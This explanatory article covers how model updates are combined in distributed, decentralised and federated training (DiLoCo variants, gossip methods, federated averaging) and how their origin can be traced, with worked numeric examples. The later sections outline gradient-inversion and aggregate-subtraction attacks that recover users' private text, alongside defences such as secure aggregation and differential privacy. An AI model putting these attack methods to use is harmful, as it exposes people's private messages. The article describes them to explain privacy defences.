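# How shared updates spread through AI training and deployment, and how their origin can be traced and governed

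## What a shared update is, and what it means to know its origin

The AI models behind chatbots, image classifiers and phone keyboards are large collections of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which, together with a model's fixed design, determine what it does with any input. A shared update is a change to a model, usually to its weights, that passes to other copies of that model or to other models. Developers share updates because a single data centre may not have enough power for a very large training run, or because the useful data sits on phones whose owners would not want to upload it. Once changes from several parties have gone into the same weights, it becomes hard to tell who contributed what. Evidence of who contributed what is called provenance.

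### A model with one weight

Suppose a model predicts the price of a taxi ride by multiplying the distance in kilometres by a single weight. The weight starts at 1, so the model predicts €1 for a one-kilometre ride. The ride cost €3. The error, measured as the squared difference, is 4.

One way to find which direction to move the weight is to nudge it and see whether the answer improves, as Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, describes in a StarTalk interview transcribed by The Singju Post. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.01 lowers the error from 4 to about 3.96. The error therefore changes at a rate of about −4 per unit of weight, and this rate is the gradient. Training multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes from 1 to 1.4.

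Hinton says that nudging weights one at a time would take far too long in a model with a billion weights, because each one has to change many times. Backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards from the error at the output to compute the gradient for every weight at once.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Here it would be a file containing the number 1.4. A learner is a machine or cluster that trains its own copy of the model and shares updates.

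Suppose two learners start from the same checkpoint, with the weight at 1. Learner A trains on the €3 ride and moves its weight by +0.4. Learner B trains on a one-kilometre ride in a more expensive city, which cost €5; its gradient is −8 and its weight moves by +0.8. They exchange these changes, average them to +0.6, and both set their weight to 1.6. The error on A's ride falls from 4 to 1.96, and the error on B's ride falls from 16 to 11.56. A's copy has improved on B's ride without training on it. B's copy is slightly worse on its own ride than it would have been alone (11.56 against 10.24), because the average is a compromise between the two changes rather than their sum.

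McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, give the rule for any number of learners:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *g*ₖ

*w*ₜ stands for the weights that all learners share at round *t*, η for the learning rate, and *g*ₖ for the gradient on learner *k*'s data. The fraction *n*ₖ / *n* is that learner's share of all the training examples, so a learner with more data counts for more. If each learner takes a single step, averaging either their gradients or their finished weights gives the same result as training on all the data on one machine. The results generally stop matching exactly when learners take many steps between exchanges, as they do in most practical schemes, including DiLoCo, a method for distant data centres.

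### Hinton's argument and its condition

Hinton based a public warning on this arithmetic. In a lecture on 25 May 2023, shortly after he left Google, he compared two ways for knowledge to spread; his summary appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Digital computers can run exact copies of a model on many machines, train each copy on different data, and pool what the copies learn by averaging their weight changes. An analog device that exploits the quirks of its own circuitry cannot do this, because its connection strengths are useful only in that one piece of hardware. A successor has to learn by imitating it, which Hinton calls slow and painful, and any knowledge not passed on is lost with the device.

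Humans are in the second position. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Sara Brown reports Hinton's example of a person who has learned a lot of quantum mechanics and needs a long time to get another person to understand it. Digital copies can exchange far more. In a podcast excerpt published by CEOInterviews as *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections share on the order of a trillion bits. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, one full set of changes to such a model would come to two terabytes. Hinton says this kind of sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

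The arithmetic is sound, but Hinton overstated the claim when he said, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." Two copies of a chatbot on two servers don't automatically share what they learn. Someone has to collect the changes, combine them and send the result back, and combining them blends what the copies learned, as in the taxi example.

Agents that average their changes must also start with matching weights. Hinton's abstract for *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* includes this condition by calling the agents "identical". The one-weight model can't show why the condition matters, because only one value of the weight gives any particular set of predictions. A model that multiplies distance by two weights in turn can show it. This model predicts €4 per kilometre whether both weights are 2 or both are −2. Averaging those two versions gives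 a model with both weights at 0, which predicts a price of €0 for every ride.

Real networks have an enormous number of such equivalents. If the internal units of a layer are reordered, and the next layer's connections are reordered to match, the network still computes exactly the same thing. Two networks that started from different random weights therefore tend to use different units for similar functions, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated parts.

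McMahan and colleagues tested this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained two networks, each on a separate set of 600 images for 240 updates, and then averaged their weights. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either original network.

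Later work measures the problem with the loss barrier. Each point on the straight line between two models' weights mixes them in some proportion. The barrier is the largest amount by which the error at any such point exceeds the average of the two models' errors, weighted in the same proportion. In the two-weight taxi model, if the true price is €4 per kilometre, the error on a one-kilometre ride is 0 at both ends of the line and 16 in the middle, so the barrier is 16.

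A shared starting point is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for averaging models. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), models that branch from a common early checkpoint can often be joined by a line with almost no barrier, and so can independently trained models once their units are suitably reordered. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, presents an algorithm that aligns several such models at once before averaging them. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that when small networks are made much wider than usual, plain averages of independently trained ones are nearly as accurate as the models they combine, even without alignment. For one image classifier at 32 times its normal width, the average lost about 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. Their experiments used simple image datasets, and they accept that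 merging independently trained models remains hard in general. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point, meaning that they received further training on narrower data, may still end up too far apart to average well, according to *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024). For the large models in use today, the safe working assumption is that averaging requires a recent common ancestor.

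### The routes by which learning travels

Weight changes are only one of the things that developers pass around.

| What travels | What the receiving side needs | Common use |
|---|---|---|
| Weight changes | A copy with the same or closely related weights | Training at several sites, or on phones |
| A whole checkpoint | Software and hardware that can run it | Publishing a model, or replacing an old version |
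| An adapter, a small separate set of weights | The base model that it modifies | Customising a model cheaply |
| Outputs used as training data | Any model that can train on them | Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs |

Models can also share knowledge through their outputs, which does not require matching weights. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) argues that people too readily identify a model's knowledge with its particular weight values, when a model of a different size can acquire much of the same knowledge from the outputs. Machines can therefore also teach each other in the slow way that humans do. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021) compares this method, called distillation, with weight sharing within a single network. It rates distillation as less effective but notes that it works even where the inputs differ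 in structure.

An AI system can learn without any change to its model's weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) sorts methods by whether the student system keeps what it took from its teacher in the model's weights, in stored objects, or in the control code around the model. For updates of the last two kinds, comparing weight files from before and after will show no difference.

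### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, ask policymakers to separate two terms that are often used interchangeably but differ in who runs the computers. Distributed training takes place across several distant sites under one coordinating organisation. OpenAI used it to train GPT-4.5, and Google used it for its Gemini 1.5 models. The main reason for spreading training across sites is electricity demand. By 2025 the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. Decentralised training uses computers that many parties contribute, with no single party in full control. Their example is the startup Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which was trained on machines that communicated over the ordinary internet and synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

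Both kinds of training rely on the same family of methods, which can cut the traffic between copies by a factor of up to 500. They differ in how centralised they are. A run can have a central server through which the copies synchronise, an organisation that assigns the work and monitors the machines, or both. A fully peer-to-peer run would have neither. New machines would join without anyone's approval, and other participants would check cryptographic proofs of their work. As of mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no training protocol that had achieved this, so "decentralised" describes what developers are working towards more than what they have built.

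A company that trains across its own data centres can record provenance by logging every machine, dataset and change. In an open run, nobody has a full record unless the participants build one. Federated learning, which McMahan and colleagues introduced, falls between the two. One server coordinates the work, but the data stays on devices that belong to other people, and only updates leave them.

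### Four questions about origin

"Where did this update come from?" is really several questions, and it helps to ask them separately:

1. Who produced the update?
2. From what data, and from what starting model?
3. Did anyone alter it on the way?
4. Which models now contain it?

If only the taxi model's final weight, 1.6, survives, nobody can work out from it who made which change. The changes were +0.4 and +0.8, but +0.6 and +0.6 would have given the same result, and so would −1 and +2.2.

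Suppose instead that B's change of +0.8 is kept and labelled with B's name. We still can't tell what data produced it, because a €5 ride produces that change at a learning rate of 0.1 and a €3 ride produces it at 0.2. The change also depends on the starting model. At a learning rate of 0.1, the €5 ride would have moved a weight of 3 by only +0.4.

Suppose someone alters B's change by intercepting it and multiplying it by ten. The average becomes +4.2, and both copies set their weight to 5.2. The averaging rule has no check to prevent this. If another developer then downloads the resulting model and trains it further, B's ride has influenced a model whose owner may never have heard of B.

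Large models leave more traces than a single number can, some of which investigators can use. But the example shows why training does not automatically preserve an update's origin. McMahan and colleagues state that their aggregation rule does not require the source of an update, so devices could send updates through an anonymising network such as Tor, and that the server does not need to keep an update after applying it.

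They offer this as a benefit, and it is one, because in some simple language models a user's update reveals exactly which words that user typed. A server that discards updates and does not receive the senders' identities protects people from that kind of exposure, but it also discards the most direct evidence for answering the first and third questions. A system that is meant to provide both privacy and provenance therefore has to be designed for both.

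A good answer to one question can also leave the others unanswered. A developer may know for certain which hospital sent an update and that it arrived intact, but have no idea which patients' records went into it.

### Why a deployment decision belongs to one version

A deployment decision is a decision to make a model available for use, based on evidence about a particular version. The evidence comes mostly from tests run on a checkpoint. With the taxi model, it would hardly matter which version was tested, because if the weight moved from 1.6 to 2.1 afterward, anyone could work out the effect on every possible ride.

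In the StarTalk interview, Hinton describes what a large model has learned as a trillion real numbers that nobody quite understands. He also gives an example of a small change with wide effects. If a language model that is good at mathematics is trained further to give wrong answers to mathematics problems, he says, it starts giving wrong answers to everything else as well, because it has learned that wrong answers are acceptable. He was recounting other people's research in conversation and gave no figures, so this is evidence that training can affect behavior beyond its target, but not of how often it does. He adds that once a developer has released a model's weights, other people can very quickly undo the training that kept it from giving harmful answers.

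Strictly, a test result for one checkpoint applies only to that checkpoint. But developers cannot repeat every test after every update, and many updates probably change little that matters. Somebody has to decide which changes are large enough to require new testing, and legal criteria for modified models are one attempt to set that threshold. Whoever decides needs to know where the update came from. If the version in use is the tested checkpoint plus one change, made by a known party using known training data, a tester can look first at the behaviour that change most likely affected. A tester who knows only that the weights are different has no obvious place to start and can safely reuse little of the old evidence.

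## How copies of a model combine what they learn during one training run

Training a large language model on one machine would take far too long, so developers train many copies at once and give each copy different text. The standard way to combine what the copies learn is data-parallel training, which repeats the exchange between the two taxi learners at every step. The machines average the gradients from all the copies, and every copy makes the same change. Because the copies also start out identical, they stay identical for the whole run.

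Data-parallel training takes a great deal of communication. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion weights on 250 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The data-parallel version exchanged 4,418 terabytes of data, and they estimated that training would take 6.75 hours with unlimited bandwidth and 1,097 hours over a one-gigabit-per-second link. Every step also has to wait for the slowest machine, and a single failure can stop all the machines. Developers can tolerate these problems inside a data centre, where the links are fast, but between distant data centres they need a way to communicate less.

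### Averaging the weights once in a while

One remedy is to let each copy train alone for *H* steps and then average the copies' weights. Researchers call this local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method of training on small random batches. If *H* is 1, local SGD is the same as data-parallel training. At the other extreme, the copies train separately for the whole run, and their weights are averaged once, at the end.

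Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that for some problems the copies lose very little by averaging their weights rarely. His proof follows the average of all the copies at every step, though training computes it only when the copies are combined. This average moves almost as it would under data-parallel training, provided the copies stay close to it, and their squared distance from it grows at most with the square of *H*, the number of steps between averages. The copies can therefore train for roughly √(*T* / *Mb*) steps between averages without slowing the learning, where *T* is the total number of steps, *M* the number of copies and *b* the number of examples each copy processes per step. Leaving constants aside, a run of a million steps on 16 copies, with one example per copy per step, would need an average only every 250 steps.

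The theorem covers only error surfaces shaped like a single smooth bowl, which neural networks don't have. Even the two-weight taxi model had two equally good solutions whose average was bad. For language models, the case for infrequent averaging rests mainly on experiments.

### DiLoCo and the outer gradient

The best-known of these experiments came from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each learner train alone for hundreds of steps, as in local SGD, but changed what happens at the meeting. Each learner subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with. The result is its outer gradient, which summarises all of its local training in one difference. The learners average their outer gradients and use the average to update the shared weights:

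Δ = (1 / *M*) Σₖ (*w*ₜ − *w*ₜ,ₖ)

*w*ₜ₊₁ = OuterOpt(*w*ₜ, Δ)

Here *w*ₜ is the shared weights at the start of round *t*, *w*ₜ,ₖ is learner *k*'s weights at the end of that round, and *M* is the number of learners. OuterOpt, the outer optimiser, turns the averaged outer gradient Δ into a change to the shared weights. The simplest outer optimiser multiplies Δ by an outer learning rate and subtracts the result from *w*ₜ.

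Suppose the shared weight is 1.0 and two learners end the round at 0.8 and 0.9. Their outer gradients are 0.2 and 0.1, which average to 0.15. With an outer learning rate of 1, the new shared weight is 1.0 − 0.15 = 0.85, the average of 0.8 and 0.9. So plain weight averaging is a special case of DiLoCo. Data-parallel training is also a special case, in which each learner takes a single plain gradient step per round.

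Plain averaging performed poorly in the DeepMind experiments. The team got its best results by adding Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the updates from earlier rounds into the current one.

In the main test, eight learners trained copies of a model with 150 million weights and combined their updates every 500 steps. Performance was measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same computation and 500 times the communication. A single learner that did all the extra steps one after another reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. Training each learner on a different kind of text worked about as well as dividing the text at random. Combining updates less often did little harm up to a point, with perplexity rising 2.9% when the interval went from 50 steps to 1,000.

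### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo cuts total traffic but sends it in bursts, because the learners have to send all the weights at once and stop training while they do. Streaming DiLoCo, the 2025 method, changes this in three ways.

First, the learners divide the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronise the fragments in turn. With two fragments, each synchronised every 100 steps, the first might synchronise at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. Dividing a 24-layer model into three-layer fragments cuts peak traffic by a factor of eight. Second, the learners keep training while a fragment is in transit, and blend the shared result into their own weights when it arrives. Third, they round each number in the outer gradient to four bits before sending it. Four bits allow only 16 different values, yet Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality. Setting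 some of the numbers to zero, another way to shrink the message, clearly reduced quality.

On the 250-billion-token job, the data exchanged fell from 4,418 terabytes to 11, and the estimated time to send it over the slow link fell from 1,097 hours to 8.75. The two models had the same error on held-out text. However, the test used only two learners, and a model with a billion weights is small by current standards.

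If learners keep training while a shared result is in transit, the result is stale when it arrives, because it was computed from older weights than the ones it now changes. Blending it in also leaves each learner with slightly different weights. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) compares several variants of DiLoCo on these two problems. Original DiLoCo avoids stale updates and leaves all copies identical after each synchronization, but its learners have to wait. Streaming DiLoCo and two later variants reduce the waiting but have both problems. The LACCO method avoids both by giving every learner two sets of weights. While the outer gradients from one set are in transit, the learner trains from the other. The paper tests the method with up to half a billion weights and 16 learners.

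### Decoupled DiLoCo

All of these methods still need every learner to turn up for each meeting. Google's next version, which Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, drops that requirement. Each learner is a group of chips that trains its own copy at its own speed and never waits for the others. A separate program, the synchroniser, runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared version of the model. A round for one fragment goes as follows:

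1. After every step, each learner reports how many steps it has taken, and how many tokens it has processed, since it last received that fragment.
2. When the fragment is due, the synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. This number is the quorum, and in most of the experiments it was one.
3. If there is time to spare, the synchroniser waits a little longer so that more learners can join. This extra wait is the grace window.
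4. The synchroniser fetches the fragment from the learners that made it in time, compares each one with the last shared version, and merges the differences.
5. It applies the outer optimiser and sends the new fragment to all learners, which overwrite their own.

The length of the grace window depends on how long a fragment may stay in transit, which was two training steps in the experiments. If each step takes 10 seconds, the limit is 20 seconds. If reaching the quorum takes 4 seconds and the exchange takes 6, 10 seconds remain, and the synchroniser may use part of that time to wait.

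The grace window largely preserved the model's quality when the synchroniser did not wait for every learner. The team trained a small model using eight learners on two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest running 18% behind the fastest. When the synchroniser waited for all eight, the chips spent 84% of their time on useful training. With a quorum of one and no grace window, this rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because most updates then contained the work of a single learner. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 and kept useful time at 100%.

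Learners that run at different speeds also process different amounts of text, so the synchroniser gives each one a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

The first factor favors learners that have processed more text. The second favors those that processed their text in fewer, larger steps, which the team treats as a sign of quality.

In the earlier example, suppose the first learner processed 100 tokens and the second 50, each in 10 steps. Multiplying each learner's tokens by its tokens per step gives weights of 100 × 10 = 1,000 and 50 × 5 = 250. The first learner processed twice as many tokens in the same number of steps, so it has four times the influence on the result, 80% compared with 20%. The merged outer gradient is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the new shared weight is 0.82 instead of 0.85.

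For most of the model, the experiments used radial-directional averaging, which averages the lengths and directions of the learners' outer gradients separately. In an ordinary weighted average, the outer gradients partly cancel because they tend to point in nearly unrelated directions, and the average gets shorter as learners are added. For example, in a model with two weights, two equally weighted learners might have outer gradients of (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). Each has length 0.2, but their ordinary average, (0.1, 0.1), has a length of only about 0.14. Radial-directional averaging gives about (0.14, 0.14), which has the full length of 0.2. With 16 learners, this method raised the average image score of a small model from 28.2 to 33.6. The table of word representations still gets an ordinary weighted average because its outer gradients point in more similar directions.

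### The results of April 2026

Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, compares it with data-parallel training on the measures below.

| Measure | Data-parallel | Decoupled DiLoCo | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed across eight data centres | 198 gigabits per second | 0.84 gigabits per second | Simulation |
| Useful training time with frequent chip failures | 27% | 88% | Simulation |
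| Average benchmark accuracy | 64.4% | 64.1% | Models actually trained |

The bandwidth figures are what a model with five billion weights and one-second steps needs to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. The 0.84 figure also assumes four-bit rounding. At 16 bits the requirement is 3.3 gigabits per second, still one-sixtieth of what data-parallel training needs.

The comparison of useful training time is less fair, because the 27% belongs to a data-parallel run that cannot continue without its failed chips. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper also simulates a data-parallel run that regroups and continues with the working chips, which reached 58%. The simulation assumes 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so a chip fails about every 26 seconds. These values are arbitrary, and the advantage shrinks on smaller or more reliable systems. With 150,000 chips, it was 98% against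 88%.

In real training runs, Decoupled DiLoCo's accuracy was fairly close to that of data-parallel training. In one test, the team trained models with five billion weights on a trillion tokens and removed computing capacity according to the simulated failures. Decoupled DiLoCo scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images, against 69.7 and 59.4 for data-parallel training. In shorter runs without failures, it matched data-parallel training on text but fell behind on images, by 2.1 points at five billion weights and 0.9 at nine billion. With a smaller model trained for much longer, it scored higher on both. The team did not compare quality on models larger than nine billion weights.

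The team also used the system to train a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners in four regions of the United States, connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in a single data centre, and more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation over the same links. The paper calls the second comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody would plan a data-parallel run on that scale with so little bandwidth. The comparison with a single data centre is better evidence that the method works over long distances.

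### Synchronising without a centre

Decoupled DiLoCo still depends on its synchroniser. Gossip methods don't need one. Each learner exchanges weights directly with a few others, and the partners change from round to round. For example, learners A, B, C and D might hold the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. If A averages with B and C with D, the first pair holds 0.85 and the second 1.05. If A then averages with C and B with D, all four reach the overall average of 0.95, though each has exchanged values with only two others. In real training the learners keep learning between exchanges, so their weights become close but never identical.

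*Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) introduces GASLoC, which combines gossip with DiLoCo's outer optimiser. Each learner compares its starting weights with its own finished weights and those of one or two random partners, then uses the average difference as its outer gradient. If every learner exchanges with every other, GASLoC is equivalent to DiLoCo. On a model of 551 million weights, with two partners per learner and 30 steps between exchanges, GASLoC matched DiLoCo's error for eight learners (2.64 for both) and was slightly worse for sixteen (2.72 against 2.67). A learner on a slow connection can take fewer steps per round so that the others do not have to wait.

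*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the copies need to agree, using eight learners to train a model with 1.5 billion weights. It splits each meeting into an average over all learners, which runs in the background, and an optional exchange between pairs, for which the learners must stop. The table gives perplexity after 30 billion tokens. All methods except data-parallel training had 100 steps between meetings. The share of time spent computing comes from a simulation of links of 200 megabits per second.

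| Method | Perplexity | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 14.85 | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 15.52 | 53% |
| Background average and pairwise exchange | 15.60 | 66% |
| Background average only | 15.91 | 100% |

Looser agreement between the copies lowers quality somewhat at each step but saves a lot of time. Training on a trillion tokens over such links would take an estimated 16 weeks with the background average alone and 29 weeks with DiLoCo.

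Gossip has tended to get worse as learners are added. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), a successor to GASLoC, largely avoids this by having each learner send less to more partners. Each learner picks the 128 weights out of every 4,096 that changed most and sends only those to half of the other learners. Changes too small to send accumulate locally until they are large enough. Learners send the values of their weights rather than the changes, because the copies differ. If A's weight moves from 1.0 to 0.9 while B's is 1.2, sending the change of -0.1 would move B's weight to 1.1 instead of the 0.9 that A learned.

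Increasing the number of learners from 8 to 128 raised the error of a model with 134 million weights by 1.3% with SPICE and by 5.6% with two-partner GASLoC. These tests trained real models on 128 simulated machines. On a seven-billion-parameter model with eight learners, SPICE's error was within 0.006 of the 2.362 that data-parallel training reached.

### What record survives

As the taxi example showed, the parts of an average can't be recovered from the average alone. To work out one learner's contribution to a plain average, an investigator needs all the others. With two learners, if the average is 0.85 and one ended at 0.8, the other must have ended at 0.9. With eight, seven would have to pool their results to work out the eighth. If the learners round their outer gradients to four bits, even a perfect reconstruction recovers only the rounded version.

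Momentum and radial-directional averaging make learners' contributions harder to separate. With momentum, an outer gradient continues to change the weights in later rounds. At DiLoCo's usual setting of 0.9, this effect shrinks by only a tenth per round, so subtracting a learner's contribution from the round in which it arrived does not remove its later effects. With radial-directional averaging, the direction and length of the combined update depend on all the learners together, so a learner's share has no fixed size to subtract.

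If a run is synchronous, anyone who has the starting checkpoint, the code and each learner's data in its original order can recover each outer gradient by repeating the training. This is possible because every learner takes part in every round and the weights in the average follow a fixed rule. The machines must also do the arithmetic in the same order as in the original run.

Repeating an asynchronous run gives a different model, because the result depends on which learners' updates arrive in time. In the weighted example, the shared weight becomes 0.82 if both learners meet the deadline. If only the first does, the weight becomes 0.80, and the new version overwrites the second learner's work on that fragment. The result also depends on which version each learner started from. Suppose the shared weight moves from 1.1 to 1.0, but a stalled learner misses the change and trains from 1.1 to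 0.9. The synchroniser compares 0.9 with the current 1.0 and records an outer gradient of 0.1, although training moved the learner's weight by 0.2.

Reconstructing a training run requires a log of which learners the synchroniser included for each round and fragment, what weight it gave each one, and which version each had started from. Decoupled DiLoCo keeps such a log, called an event tape. At every step, each worker records its token counts, any failure or recovery, and a vector clock, which lists the latest step it has on record for each of the other workers. The system can use the tape to replay the decisions in order and produce bit-for-bit identical model weights, even under different hardware conditions.

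The team made the tape for debugging and simulating failures, and it has limits as evidence of origin. It records counts and timings but no outer gradients, so finding out what one learner contributed means repeating the training from an earlier checkpoint with the original data. It is also reliable only if the workers report honestly. That is a reasonable assumption inside one company, but not in an open run such as Covenant-72B, whose participants need not trust one another. An outsider would also want the tape to be signed.

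Gossip runs have no synchroniser to keep a record of updates. If the learners draw their partners from a shared random sequence, a record of that sequence shows who was meant to exchange with whom. But Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues tested a version of SPICE in which learners stop waiting at a deadline, and on a badly slowed network an average of only 2.48 of the four expected messages arrived in time. Only the receiving learner can log which ones arrived. Since each sender selects which weights to send, the list of contributors also differs from one weight to the next. A value received in one round may also include changes that the sender has been storing for many rounds.

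One learner's log would not be enough either. In the example with four learners, A never exchanged anything with D, yet a quarter of A's final value came from D through C. An investigator would need both A's and C's logs to discover this, and in a long training run would need the log of every learner that took part.

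## How updates from private devices are combined without being seen

A phone keyboard suggests better words if its model has learned from what people type, including private messages. Federated learning lets a developer train on this text without collecting it, because only updates leave the phones. DiLoCo works in much the same way, but it trains on machines in data centres. Phones go offline without warning, hold very different amounts of data, and belong to people who may not want anyone to know what they typed.

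### Federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues named the basic method federated averaging. One round goes as follows:

1. The server picks a random sample of the available devices. Phones typically volunteer only while they are plugged in and on free wi-fi.
2. It sends them the current weights.
3. Each device trains on its own data, often going through it several times.
4. Each device returns its new weights and the number of examples it trained on.
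5. The server averages the returned weights, counting each device in proportion to its examples.
6. The average becomes the new model, which the server sends to the next sample of devices.

As a formula:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *w*ₜ,ₖ

As before, *w*ₜ,ₖ is device *k*'s weights at the end of round *t*. The fraction *n*ₖ / *n* is its share of the examples, here counted only over the sampled devices. Suppose a phone with 300 examples ends the round with a weight of 1.2, and a phone with 100 examples ends with 2.0. The new shared weight is 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 1.4. In the original experiments, training for longer on each device cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with exchanging gradients at every step.

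### What an update reveals

If the server can read a phone's update, it can sometimes learn which words the user typed, even though the text stays on the phone. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. Many language models have weights for each word in their vocabulary, and training changes some of these weights only when that word appears. If a user types "biopsy", those weights change for "biopsy" but not for words the user never typed.

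Newer attacks recover much of the text itself. A layer's gradient is built from the vectors that went into the layer, so it narrows down which words could have produced it. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) starts from random vectors and adjusts them until they fit the gradient. On a version of Google's Gemma 3 with four billion weights, the reconstructed text scored over 70% on a measure of word overlap with the original, even after the researchers added a little noise to the gradient, enough to defeat the best earlier attack.

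### Secure aggregation

The server can compute the average from the sum of the updates, so it doesn't need to see any individual update. Bonawitz and colleagues designed secure aggregation, a protocol that gives the server only the sum.

Suppose phone A holds the number 3 and phone B holds 5. They agree on a random mask of 7, which they do not send to the server. A adds the mask and sends 10. B subtracts it and sends −2. The server adds the two messages and gets 8, the correct sum. It cannot determine whether the phones held 3 and 5 or, say, 1 and 7, because 1 and 7 with a mask of 9 would produce the same messages.

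The real protocol uses arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. If the numbers wrap at 100, B sends 98 instead of −2, and the total of 108 becomes 8. When the phones choose the mask at random from all 100 values, every possible message is equally likely, so a single message reveals nothing. With more phones, each pair has its own mask, which one phone adds and the other subtracts. To get a weighted average, each phone multiplies its update by its number of examples, then masks both the product and the number of examples.

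If B loses its connection after agreeing on the mask, the server is left with A's 10 and can't remove the 7. Each phone therefore splits the secret behind its masks into pieces and gives them to the other phones in advance, so that a large enough group can restore a missing phone's masks. But then the server could falsely report that a phone had dropped out, obtain its masks and read its update. To prevent this, every phone also adds a private mask. The other phones will help the server remove either a phone's shared masks or its private mask, but never both.

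The protocol still works if up to a third of the phones drop out. With 1,024 phones and about a million 16-bit numbers per update, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. The server must be honest during setup, because the phones exchange keys through it and a dishonest server could substitute its own.

### Limiting what the sum reveals

A sum can give people away too, since A can subtract its own 3 from the total of 8 to find B's 5.

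*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) uses this subtraction to attack language models. The attacker is a participant who receives the model before and after a round, works out the average gradient from the difference, and subtracts its own share. It then identifies which words the others used and assembles them into candidate sentences. For each candidate, it computes the gradient the sentence would have produced and checks whether the average contains it. Subtracting the gradients of confirmed sentences makes the remaining sentences easier to find, so the attacker repeats the process until it finds no more.

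This attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly in tests where earlier attacks could not recover a single complete one, and every sentence it returned was genuine. The attack assumes that the server releases a plain average of raw gradients. Secure aggregation would not stop it, because the attacker never looks at an individual update.

Differential privacy addresses this problem by limiting how much any one person can affect the result. It takes two steps:

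- **Clipping:** If an update is longer than a fixed limit, the system shrinks it to that limit. With a limit of 5, it divides an update of length 20 by four.
- **Noise:** The system adds random numbers to the sum. Their typical size is the clipping limit times a noise multiplier. With a limit of 5 and a multiplier of 7, it is 35 for each weight.

If 6,500 devices take part, dividing the sum by 6,500 leaves noise of about 0.005 on each weight of the average. One device can move the average by at most 5 / 6,500, or about 0.0008, so the noise hides its contribution. A pattern that thousands of devices share adds up and remains visible.

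The formal guarantee compares two training runs, one with all of a person's data and one with none of it. For any set *S* of possible results, it requires

P(result with the data is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without the data is in *S*) + δ

and the same with the two runs swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Google usually reports a related number, ρ, which is also better when smaller. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, give conversions for a δ of one in ten billion. A ρ of 0.32 corresponds to an ε of 5.13, and a ρ of 0.89 to an ε of 9.01. Leaving δ aside, a person's data can make a result at most about 170 times more likely in the first case and about 8,200 times in the second. These are worst-case limits, and real attacks may achieve far less, but a factor of 8,200 is not much of a promise by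 itself.

### Gboard

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is one of the largest systems to use these methods. By 2023, Xu and colleagues had trained more than twenty Gboard language models with differential privacy and launched them, each with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights. Each training round used at least 6,500 devices and a noise multiplier of 7, and ρ ranged from about 0.2 to 2.

Privacy depended heavily on the number of users. The next-word model for Brazilian Portuguese drew on an estimated 16.6 million devices and reached a ρ of 0.45 after 3,600 rounds. For European Portuguese, with about 830,000 devices, ρ was 1.86 after only 530 rounds. Because the population was smaller, the same phone could take part up to eight times, compared with three in Brazil, and each participation reveals a little more. Two of the models also used secure aggregation, which made training notably slower.

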